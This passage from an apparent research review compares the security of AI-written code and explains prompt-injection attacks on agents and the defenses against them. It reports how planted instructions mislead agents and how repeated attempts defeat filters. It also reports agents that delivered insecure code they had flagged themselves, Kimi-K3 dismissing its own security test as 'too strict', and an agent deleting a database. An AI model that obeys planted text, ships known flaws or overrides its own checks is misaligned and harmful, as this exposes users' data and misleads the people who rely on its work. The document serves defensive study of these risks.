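*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code projects, found that people undid Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. Commits by the three agents in that analysis were also less likely than chance would predict to come just before a bug fix in the same file. This is good evidence that AI code doesn't break more often in ways people notice, but much weaker evidence about security, because an app with a missing permission check runs normally and people may not notice anything to fix.

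How makers' apps compare with professional ones may also depend on the programming language. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compares code that AI probably wrote with similar human code, and finds that the security differences vary by language. The apps in Deng and colleagues' study are mostly web apps in JavaScript and related languages, so a comparison across all software would not settle the question.

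### Keys left in public code

Leaked credentials are easier to compare, because a program can search for them in AI-assisted and human commits in the same way. GitGuardian, which sells tools for this, monitors public GitHub commits for passwords, keys and other secrets. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a record 28.65 million new secrets were leaked in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The number of commits grew by 43%, so leaks per commit fell slightly.

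In the same year, 3.2% of the commits that Claude Code had co-signed leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian's monthly figures show that the Claude Code rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December it had fallen to 13, level with human commits.

GitGuardian notes that the decline coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and suggests that the model or the tools around it had improved. But the users had also changed. Claude Code signed 22 public commits in January and 2.16 million in December, so the early rates come from a few early adopters.

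The annual and monthly figures are also inconsistent. The annual rate of 3.2% means at least 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, which is more than in the worst month, and an average can't exceed its highest input. GitGuardian presumably calculated the figures differently, so the general rise and fall is more trustworthy than the exact ratio.

Commit size complicates the comparison further. From April, Claude Code's commits were on average about twice as long as human ones, so if they leaked twice as often, the risk per line would be about the same. The comparison also relies on signatures to identify Claude Code's commits. When someone removes the signature or uses a tool that leaves none, the commit looks human, which would make the two groups seem more alike than they are.

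GitGuardian (2026) suggests in its press release that less experienced developers may lack security awareness and ignore an AI tool's warnings. This is plausible, but the company didn't measure anyone's experience. Its data cover everyone who publishes code on GitHub, including many professionals, and leave out people who build apps but never publish their code there.

The figures for Supabase are more relevant to makers, because so many AI-built apps use it. GitGuardian counted more than 248,600 leaked Supabase credentials in 2025, nearly eleven times as many as in 2024. The company did not separate secret keys from public ones, so the number of dangerous leaks is unknown.

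GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal code projects it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It attributes the gap to people taking less care when they think no outsider will look. Internal projects mostly belong to companies, so the gap may be different for makers. A platform's privacy setting can also fail, as Lovable's did in 2026, when the database credentials in one project's code became readable.

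GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in the configuration files for MCP servers and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Popular setup guides, including official ones, tell users to write their keys directly into these files, so a maker who follows such a guide and then publishes the project leaks the key.

The owner of a leaked key has to cancel it with the service that issued it, because someone may have copied the key before it was removed from the code. Many owners never do this: when GitGuardian retested working secrets that had leaked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

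### Vulnerability records traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* (2026), a public tracker, covers flaws that people have already reported and repaired. For the period from May 1, 2025, to March 24, 2026, it lists 78 vulnerability records in which AI-generated code introduced the flaw, 43 of them rated Critical or High. In one recent entry, someone without an account could gain an administrator's rights. The access-control failures that Deng and colleagues found in small apps therefore also occur in software important enough to get an official record.

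Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* (2026) explains how the researchers trace a flaw to an AI tool. They start with the commit that fixed the flaw and find the earlier commit that added the faulty lines. They check that earlier commit for the signatures of 40 AI tools, including Lovable and Replit's agent. If they find one, they use a language model to judge whether the commit caused the flaw or only changed the same file.

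The 78 records make up 0.2% of the 46,831 security notices, but this is not a reliable measure of the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes. The researchers could trace a repair for only 24% of the notices, and many AI-written commits carry no signature. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the project, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that an earlier count of 74 was a lower bound, not a ratio. He cited the AI assistant OpenClaw, which has more than 300 security notices and seems to be largely vibe-coded. The team could confirm AI's role in only about 20 of them because most of the traces were gone. Zhao estimates that the true total is five to ten times what the team detects, or roughly 400 to 800 records. That estimate is based on projects like OpenClaw, which may not be typical.

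The monthly count of new records rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026). AI was also writing more code over those months, so the rise doesn't show that the code was getting less secure. Nobody can calculate a rate without knowing the total amount of AI-written code in the software concerned.

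The tracker also leaves out most of what makers build. People usually file vulnerability records for software that many others install, so an app like the hairdresser's booking app would hardly ever get one, even if it leaked badly. The tracker excludes closed-source apps and flaws without a public fix too. The best-known record about AI-built apps, for Lovable's open tables, would probably be excluded because there was no single fix to trace.

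## Controlled tests of models, prompts and coding tools

An audit shows which flaws a finished app has, but not whether a better model or a different prompt would have avoided them. To find out, researchers have to give an AI system the same task repeatedly and change one condition at a time. Deng and colleagues did this with 70 flaws from their own audit, restoring the code to the moment before each flaw appeared and having an agent do the same job again.

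### Seventy flaws replayed

The researchers considered only flaws for which they could recover the earlier code, reconstruct the original task and judge the outcome clearly. They drew a random sample of these flaws, covering seven of the eight failure modes. They left out hallucination because it is hard to reproduce.

Suppose an agent responded to a login error in an app by adding a second, unprotected login. To replay this case, the researchers start from the version with the login error and write a new prompt that asks for the same repair without mentioning the security requirement. They then read the agent's code to see whether it contains the same flaw or a similar one.

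The baseline runs used an unmodified harness, a short prompt of the kind a non-expert would write, and GPT-5.6 Terra, the second strongest of three OpenAI models. Seven other configurations each changed one thing. Every flaw had three runs in each configuration, for a total of 210 runs per configuration and 1,680 overall.

| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned | Share |
|---|---|---|
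| None | 54 | 25.7% |
| Prompt asks for code "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Harness includes security-hardening instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

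Two easy measures each cut the rate by more than half: adding a published set of security instructions to the harness, and adding a few words to the prompt. Neither requires the maker to know which protection is missing, and an app platform could apply both to every project without asking. Deng and colleagues changed only one thing at a time, so it is unknown whether the two measures together would work better than either alone.

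Asking the agent to review its changes prevented the flaw in only four more runs than the baseline, a difference that could easily be chance. The request probably helped so little because it gives the agent no new standard to check against. An agent that left out a permission check while writing the cancel function may also miss the omission when rereading the code.

The detailed technical prompt did the most damage, raising the rate for all seven failure modes. The researchers conclude from the agents' working records that the agents followed such prompts more literally and used less of their own judgment about security. This matters for makers, who can easily copy a technical prompt from a tutorial or have a chatbot write one. Deng and colleagues advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. All the prompts deliberately left out the security requirement, which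 a careful expert would have included, so the result does not mean that expertise is harmful.

Choosing a stronger model helped only up to a point. The flaw returned much less often with Terra than with Luna, but it returned in one more run out of 210 with Sol, the strongest of the three, than with Terra.

### What the two measures missed

Both successful measures reduced flaws from hidden security rules, the largest group in the audit. These flaws returned in 24.2% of baseline runs, 9.1% of runs with the hardened harness and 6.1% of runs with the production-ready prompt.

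Flaws caused by repairs that remove a protection were harder to prevent. They came back in 48.1% of baseline runs, the highest rate of any group, and in 25.9% of runs with either measure. The hairdresser would face this risk whenever she pastes an error message into the chat and asks the AI system to make it go away.

The hardened harness made no difference to flaws caused by forgotten tasks, such as a password check that a developer had put off in a code comment. These flaws recurred in 6 of 21 runs both with and without the harness. The production-ready prompt reduced this to 3 of 21, perhaps because asking the agent to finish the app for real use leads it to look for unfinished work.

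No configuration eliminated every flaw, and half of the 70 flaws recurred in at least three of the eight configurations. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and configuration, three identical runs gave different results. The same request may therefore produce a safe app for one maker and an unsafe one for another, and a platform that tests a new safeguard with a single run per task can mistake chance variation for improvement.

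### Noticing a risk and leaving it in

In 90 (21%) of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned, the agent's record shows that it identified the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. It often added a warning, a code comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. A code comment doesn't help a maker who never opens the code. Deng and colleagues recommend preventing the agent from completing a task while a risk is unresolved, but this would work only for risks that the agent mentions.

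The other 344 failed runs contain no such admission, but this does not prove that the model lacked the necessary knowledge. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a simple reminder in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They gave coding agents 450 programming tasks whose descriptions never mentioned security, then repeated the tasks on four of the models with one added sentence asking for code that was also secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

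| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

The sentence gave the models no information about the individual flaws, so three of them must already have been able to avoid many of them. The security gains came with almost no change in the share of solutions that worked. However, more than half of the tasks still ended without a secure solution, and DeepSeek's model barely benefited. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that current models still lack some of the knowledge needed to write secure code.

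Agents can also fail to keep a protection they have already written or tested for. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which Kimi-K3's own tests found a security problem, but the model responded that "the test is too strict" and left the code as it was. Compagna's *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026) describes a less deliberate case. Claude Code had to write a component that keeps users' files inside one folder, and its first draft checked every way of reaching the files. The editing tool rejected the draft because the agent had not yet read the file it was replacing. When the agent wrote the code again, it left out one of the checks.

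A harness could catch some of these cases by listing the risks and checks an agent mentions and comparing that list with the final code. The replay did not test this. Its hardened harness supplied security instructions, but the agent still had to apply them.

### How far the replay can be trusted

The researchers chose tasks that had already gone wrong once, so the 25.7% is not the chance that an ordinary request produces a flaw. Comparisons between configurations are more reliable, because the researchers tested all eight on the same 70 tasks.

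The three repeats on each flaw are not independent, so 210 runs contain less information than 210 separate flaws would. Even with the most cautious approach, counting each flaw only once, the improvement from each of the two successful measures is a little more than twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so it is probably real. The rise with the weaker model is less certain, at about 1.8 standard errors. Some groups are too small to interpret. For example, flaws from insecure instructions rose from 1 run in 12 to 3 in 12 with the production-ready prompt.

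The experiment probably understates the total risk because it counted only the return of the original flaw or a similar one. A run could count as safe even if the agent introduced a different kind of flaw or failed to build the feature properly.

The researchers also wrote the prompts themselves, including the "non-expert" ones. Each run consisted of one task, whereas a maker exchanges messages with the AI system for days, and early decisions can affect later ones. OpenAI has since replaced the GPT-5.6 models with GPT-6, so the rates no longer describe its newest models.

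### Five tools build the same three apps

In December 2025 the security startup Tenzai tested whole apps instead of single changes. According to SecurityWeek, Tenzai gave five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin) identical prompts for the same three apps. The 15 resulting apps contained 69 vulnerabilities, an average of 4.6 per app.

Tenzai originally set out to find which tool was best for security, its researcher Ori David told Holmes and McLaughlin in *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*. The test found no clear winner, since each tool's three apps contained between 13 and 16 flaws. With so few apps, a difference of three flaws is weak evidence that one tool is more secure than another. Tenzai also told the reporters that attackers could trick the sites into sending them money or leaking sensitive data.

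The types of flaw are more informative than the total number. Tenzai reported no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting in any of the apps, in a summary of its findings for the AppSec Day Israel conference. These flaws, which allow injection attacks on the database and on other visitors' browsers respectively, have been among the most common in web applications for many years.

Tenzai says the agents did well where a standard protection already exists. They consistently used database queries that keep a visitor's text separate from the command. They often did not clean visitors' text to prevent cross-site scripting, but the frameworks they used to build the pages made that text harmless.

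A framework cannot supply an app's own access rules, so Tenzai's explanation fits the audit by Deng and colleagues, in which access-control failures were the largest group. The two studies' results differ on injection, which affected 54% of the audited apps. Tenzai's 15 apps came from three descriptions, while the 200 audited apps probably contained many more places where an agent had bypassed the framework's protection.

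### Veracode's flat average

Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws, has the longest series of test results, which shows almost no progress. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks covering four kinds of flaw in four programming languages. In each task, a model completes an unfinished function using a comment that describes what the function should do, and Veracode's scanner checks the code for a known flaw. The instructions don't mention security.

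Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) found that models wrote secure code in 56% of tasks on average, compared with 55% in the first report in 2025. Of the 11 newly tested models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. Models specialized for programming were no safer than general ones, and large models scored only two percentage points higher than small ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the rest.

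Models avoided some types of flaw far more often than others. According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), they avoided SQL injection in 83% of the relevant tasks and weak encryption in 87%, but cross-site scripting in only 15%. They avoided log injection, in which a visitor's text can forge entries in an app's activity log, in 12%. These four rates average 49%, not the overall 56%, although each type has the same number of tasks, so Veracode presumably calculated the four rates and the overall average from different sets of models.

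Veracode and Tenzai measured different things, so Veracode's 15% for cross-site scripting can be consistent with Tenzai's finding of no exploitable cases. Veracode's scanner examines a function that a model wrote without an agent's tools. Tenzai attacked finished apps, in which the framework could make up for an insecure function. Tenzai's method is closer to the real risk for someone who builds a whole app with a modern framework, though its sample is much smaller.

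The Veracode average also doesn't measure access control, because none of the four flaw types involves it. A model could become much better at deciding who may read a booking without raising its score. Models have made almost no progress on log injection and cross-site scripting, which make up half of the tasks and keep the average low.

In early 2026, the security company Armis reported that older and cheaper commercial models produced the most vulnerabilities in its tests, and it singled out Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also wrote that these models had become less secure than their predecessors because they produce working code at the expense of security. If Armis is right, newer models are not automatically safer, but the choice of model matters more than Veracode's averages suggest.

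### Harder tests with real attacks

Other benchmarks run the code and check whether an attack succeeds, which is more reliable than scanning the text. In *BaxBench*, models write the server side of small web apps from a description, and about half of the working programs were insecure. Explicit security requirements made the programs less likely to work. This trade-off may have become less important, since the reminder from Wu and colleagues hardly affected whether newer models' code worked. The original *BaxBench* results date from early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 was the strongest model tested, and are now mainly of historical interest.

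The SusVibes benchmark, described in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), uses larger projects. An agent receives an existing codebase and a request for a feature that human developers had once built with a security flaw and later fixed. Separate tests check whether the agent's version works and whether it has the same flaw. SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code most often, solving 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both correct and secure.

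*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* also reports that hints about the likely type of flaw raised security by only about three percentage points and lowered the share of working solutions by up to seven. Wu and colleagues' much vaguer reminder raised security by 15 to 21 points for three newer models. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that newer models are better at acting on a security instruction.

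*SecureVibeBench*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, returns agents to the point at which human developers first introduced a flaw, much as the replay by Deng and colleagues does. Its 105 tasks come from 41 C and C++ projects. The best agent produced correct and secure code in 23.8% of the tasks, according to PaperNotes' summary of the paper. Agents sometimes avoided the original flaw but added a new one, a kind of failure that the replay did not count. C and C++ are rarely used for web apps, and their typical flaws involve memory handling, so the percentage is weak evidence of how agents would perform on an app like the hairdresser's.

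The benchmark by Wu and colleagues is the most demanding of these. It is based on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. Each vulnerability appears in three versions, which require the agent to write a missing function, a whole file or a large part of the project. Claude Fable 5 did best of the six agents, producing working and secure code in 25.1% of the tasks. It handled only about 12% of the vulnerabilities securely in all three versions, so success in one version is poor evidence that a model will avoid the same flaw elsewhere.

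Agents' code was no less secure when they wrote more of the project. GPT-5.6 Sol did best when it had to rebuild a large part of the project, producing working, secure code in nearly a third of those tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code is more likely to recreate the flawed original, whereas an agent designing the whole component can choose its own checks. This is mildly encouraging for makers, whose apps usually start from nothing. Tests confined to a single function may therefore understate how well agents would do on a new app.

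The types of flaw follow a similar pattern to those Tenzai found. The six agents handled memory safely in 34% of the relevant tasks, where the protection is usually a check next to the line of code that needs it. They succeeded in 18% of the access-control tasks and in fewer than 1% of the tasks that required the app to withhold sensitive information.

Many of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max was both tested and used to help write the tasks. It ranked in the middle, so there is no sign of an advantage. The researchers favored vulnerabilities with long repairs in large projects, which makes the benchmark's tasks harder than those involved in most apps built by non-programmers.

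### Whether stronger models write safer code

The security company Endor Labs has been running an extended version of SusVibes on new models since February 2026. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists 21 combinations of tool and model tested by the end of May, and the best produced working, secure code in 24% of the tasks. In September, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported 37.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

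| Tool | Model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% |
| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% |
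| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% |

Newer models are safer on this benchmark, partly because they produce more working code, and only working solutions can count as secure. The share of working solutions that are secure has also risen, from about 13% with Claude Sonnet 4 to 43% with Fable 5.1. The other 57% of Fable 5.1's working solutions still have the flaw, and Haynes points out that ordinary tests don't reveal which ones.

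Memorization could explain part of the improvement, because the original repairs are public and a model may have seen them in training. It may then reproduce a repair without having recognized the danger. According to *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026), Endor Labs looks for signs of this, such as a copied comment that appears nowhere in the task, and removes confirmed cases from the score. It removed 38 cases for Claude Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. Because Astra had no confirmed cases, its improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is the best evidence of real progress.

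The choice of coding tool can matter as much as a new model generation. Endor Labs also ran Claude Fable 5 in Cursor, where it scored 29%, compared with 19% in Claude Code. Both tools produced working code in 13 tasks where only Cursor's was secure, and in three where only Claude Code's was. Compagna found that Cursor's solutions were usually more complete and applied a protection everywhere it was needed. Each combination ran only once per task, so luck may explain some of the gap, though 13 to 3 is lopsided. Endor Labs sells a security harness for coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

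These results seem to conflict with Veracode's flat average and with the replay, in which Sol did no better than Terra. Timing explains part of the difference. Veracode published its latest results before Endor Labs tested Fable 5.1 and Astra. Before those tests, OpenAI's models had also stayed between 20% and 22% on Endor Labs' benchmark over three versions. The replay compared models of different strengths within one generation, so it is weak evidence about the next generation.

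The instructions also differ. Endor Labs tells every agent to follow security best practices, without revealing that the task involves a known flaw, while Veracode doesn't mention security. If newer models have mainly improved at following security instructions, their scores would rise on Endor Labs' tasks and stay flat on Veracode's. The reminder experiment makes this plausible, but nobody has published a test of Fable 5.1 or Astra on the same tasks with and without such an instruction. This gap is important for makers because they are unlikely to add the instruction themselves, though a platform could add it for them.

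GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in three of the tests, is the clearest example of how much the type of test matters. In the replay, the flaw returned in 26% of its runs, so about three-quarters avoided it. Yet Sol produced working and secure code in only 25% of Wu and colleagues' tasks and 20% of Endor Labs'. These two benchmarks require the code to work, and they use flaws from large, established projects, including some that experienced developers had overlooked. The replay used flaws from small web apps, and a standard precaution would have prevented many of them.

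The prompts may also contribute to the gap. Wu and colleagues describe a missing function in about 250 lines of technical detail, which is closer to the replay's detailed prompt than to a maker's short request. If such detail makes agents interpret requests more literally, as Deng and colleagues observed, the benchmarks may underestimate how safely an agent would handle the hairdresser's request. But a short request leaves more for the agent to guess, and guessing wrong about who may see which bookings would cause an access-control failure.

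Stronger models alone may not solve that problem. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the three models that benefited from the reminder reached about 50% on memory safety and file handling, but scores stayed low on tasks that required withholding information. Salons differ on whether one hairdresser may read another's client notes, so a model has to ask the maker or assume the narrowest access until told otherwise.

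## Theory and tests of ways to limit AI agents

Nothing a customer types into a booking note can change what an owner-only rule on the hairdresser's bookings table does, but an assistant that reads the note has no such protection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

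An app can fully prevent that attack, SQL injection, by sending the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no separate channel for text that it should only read. It receives the hairdresser's instructions and the customer's note as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts what comes next.

Developers can mark outside text as data, train the model to give their own instructions priority, or search incoming text for signs of an attack. David C expects these measures to reduce the risk but not remove it, because they add a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself doesn't make. David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with more authority than the strangers who can mislead it, and using ordinary software to limit what it can do once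 someone has misled it.

SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of leaks, and David C fears that AI agents will repeat the pattern. That history is also encouraging for makers, because good defaults protect even people who have never heard of the attack.

### Three conditions for a leak

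Willison's "lethal trifecta", which the Supabase assistant illustrated, identifies the abilities that make an agent dangerous in combination. The argument that Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, makes for it has four premises:

1. A language model follows instructions in the text it reads and cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are.
2. The agent reads text that an outsider can write, such as an email or a web page.
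3. The agent can read private data.
4. The agent can send information to a place where the outsider can collect it.

So an outsider can write text that makes the agent fetch the private data and send it out. The app's maker can change what the agent reads, which data it can reach and where it can send things, but only the model's developer can change how the model treats instructions.

An agent can send information out without an email account, so this ability is easy to overlook. Opening a web page, loading an image or showing the user a link can each carry data to an outsider. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Images in such an email could pass data to an outsider when the user opened it.

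Companies have usually fixed leaks like this by blocking the route by which data leaves. They can do this for their own products but not for a combination that a user has put together. A user who connects a mailbox from one company to a customer file from another may create all the conditions for a leak, even if neither product meets them alone.

The argument shows only that a leak is possible. Willison accepts that models don't obey every planted instruction, but considers even a defense that works 99% of the time inadequate for security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

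### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the argument into a rule for designers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes text from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

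An agent that needs all three should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. Meta's rule covers more than leaks, because it applies to the changes an agent makes as well as the messages it sends. An email that makes the assistant cancel every booking in the salon would do harm even if no data left the database.

Meta's main example is an email assistant much like the hairdresser's. The hairdresser could let hers read messages only from people she trusts, but then it couldn't answer new customers. She could keep it away from private data, but then it couldn't look up a booking. She could also let it write only to trusted recipients, or approve each reply before it goes out, which is safer than full automation but leaves her with much of the work.

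An obvious objection to the rule is that people want agents for tasks that need all three properties. Meta concedes that the rule will be hard to apply to some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background, where asking a person for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It hopes that other AI systems can eventually give that approval. But those systems would also be language models, and an attacker may be able to mislead them too.

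The rule also does not cover accidents, as Meta acknowledges. One of Meta's examples is a coding agent that reads only trusted text and can change production systems. That agent satisfies the rule but could still delete a database by mistake, as Replit's agent did.

Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at a more precise principle in an exchange on X, which David C quotes with approval. When a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. Suppose the hairdresser's assistant uses Ana's access instead of the secret key to look up bookings whenever it handles a message from Ana. Row-level security then applies again, and a command hidden in the message can retrieve only what Ana could already see.

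The assistant would keep all three abilities with much less risk, but this requires reliable authentication. Anyone can put Ana's name on an email, so Ana would have to log in and write from inside the app. The assistant would also need a separate function that returns free appointment times without revealing who booked the others.

### One filter and a hundred attempts

Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 planted instructions, and an attacker tries 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

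1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The calculation supports Willison's point about failing grades, but real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the filter recognizes 99 of 100 wordings of an attack and always misses the other. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, because the filter gives the same result each time. An attacker who tries each wording once is certain to succeed, even though the filter's average failure rate is 1% in both cases.

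Test results show how much this matters. The security firm Gray Swan attacked Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results. One attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten did so 33.6% of the time, and at least one of a hundred 63%. Independent attempts would have given about 38% and 99%. The likely explanation is that some situations resisted nearly every attack while others gave way easily, so that later attempts often repeated earlier failures. (The match with the 63% in the example is a coincidence, since the single-attempt rate here was almost five times as high.)

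Dependence can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failed attempt will do better on later ones. Because many agents run on the same model, an email that misleads one may mislead many others, so failures can occur across a platform at the same time.

When an attacker tries repeatedly, the model's failed actions can reveal the attack before it succeeds, so David C recommends logging what the model reads and does. A maker is unlikely to read these logs, so the platform would have to monitor them.

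### How often newer models give in

The newest attack success rates come from system cards, the reports AI companies publish about tests of their models. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results from a larger Gray Swan benchmark, made with the British and American government institutes for AI testing. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.4% and 4.8%. With fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and in between 24% and 53% against most others.

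These percentages depend on the attacks in the benchmark. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that on an earlier version of the benchmark, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within fifteen attempts only 2.0% of the time. Its rate more than doubled after Gray Swan's data grew by nine scenarios and 670 attacks. On the earlier version, the rate was 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4% and 43.9% for the weaker GPT-5.6 models Terra and Luna. A maker who chooses a cheaper model for an email assistant may therefore also be choosing one that strangers can mislead more easily.

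In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 had few failures when attacks came directly through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An assistant that reads customers' emails is exposed to the second kind of attack.

Anthropic also tested how much protection its safeguards add. One is a set of probes that check incoming text for planted instructions before the model acts on it. Another, auto mode, combines the probes with a classifier that automatically blocks dangerous actions.

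| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Safeguard | Successful attempts, without → with | Scenarios with at least one success, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | Probes | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Probes | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | Probes | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | Auto mode | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

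The coding rates are much higher than the benchmark's 1.0%, but they come from attacks by a program that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 scenarios and allowed 200 attempts at each. Few people who attack a salon's AI assistant could prepare so thoroughly. Against the stronger program, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would have worked, but only two more scenarios withstood every attempt, so the probes made little difference against an attacker who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

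Another safeguard caused most of the failures in the coding tests. When Fable 5.1's filter for cybersecurity misuse flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. All the successful attacks by the stronger program came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Anthropic says it is working on how the filters interact.

The zero for browsing is encouraging, but it comes from 110 scenarios with attacks that people developed against an older model. If auto mode failed in 2.7% of such scenarios, a test of 110 would still show no failures about one time in twenty. The company warns that a model can do well on a fixed set of known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. Researchers have defeated many published defenses by adapting attacks to each defense.

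A comparison between companies agrees with the benchmark. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with its automatic review. Without these checks, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models on average and 19.03% for Sol. Most of Claude's protection in this test therefore came from the models themselves. The test excluded the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI has since updated its automatic review.

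Schneier, a security specialist, concludes that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, but that defenses in specific cases have become much better. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. An attack success rate of 1% within fifteen attempts is a large improvement for someone whose assistant is rarely attacked, but it is still too high for an agent that could send a whole customer list to anyone.

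### Separating the plan from the text

If a model can't separate instructions from data, the software around it may be able to. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. In CaMeL, one model turns the user's request into a plan before it reads any outside text. A second model reads the outside text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data may go.

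For the salon, the plan might be to read a message, extract the date the customer wants, look up free times and reply to the sender. A planted instruction could still produce a wrong date, but it could not add a step that sends the customer list to a stranger, because the plan is made before the model reads the message. This approach comes closer than any filter to the separate channels that solved SQL injection.

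This design makes the assistant less flexible. A customer may write, "Cancel mine, and if my daughter's is on Friday, move it to Saturday." The assistant can work out the necessary steps only after reading this message, but the design tries to prevent it from choosing steps that way. Somebody also has to write the rules about where data may go, which requires the same decisions about access that makers already find hard.

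Willison points out that such designs are for developers who build a whole system and don't help people who connect finished tools themselves. A maker would benefit only if the app platform or agent service already had the separation built in.

### Closing the exits

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and websites an agent can reach, so it can limit the damage after an attack succeeds. Some services restrict only outside connections. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the web requests through which stolen data could leave. A planted instruction can still distort an answer, but there are fewer ways for it to leak data. Willison likes that the restriction doesn't depend on an AI system's judgment, which an attacker could influence.

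Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said that users lose some functionality in this mode and that it is "not meant for everyone". He recommends it for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they do or what data they handle. A hairdresser who holds the phone numbers of several hundred customers is unlikely to see herself as being at higher risk.

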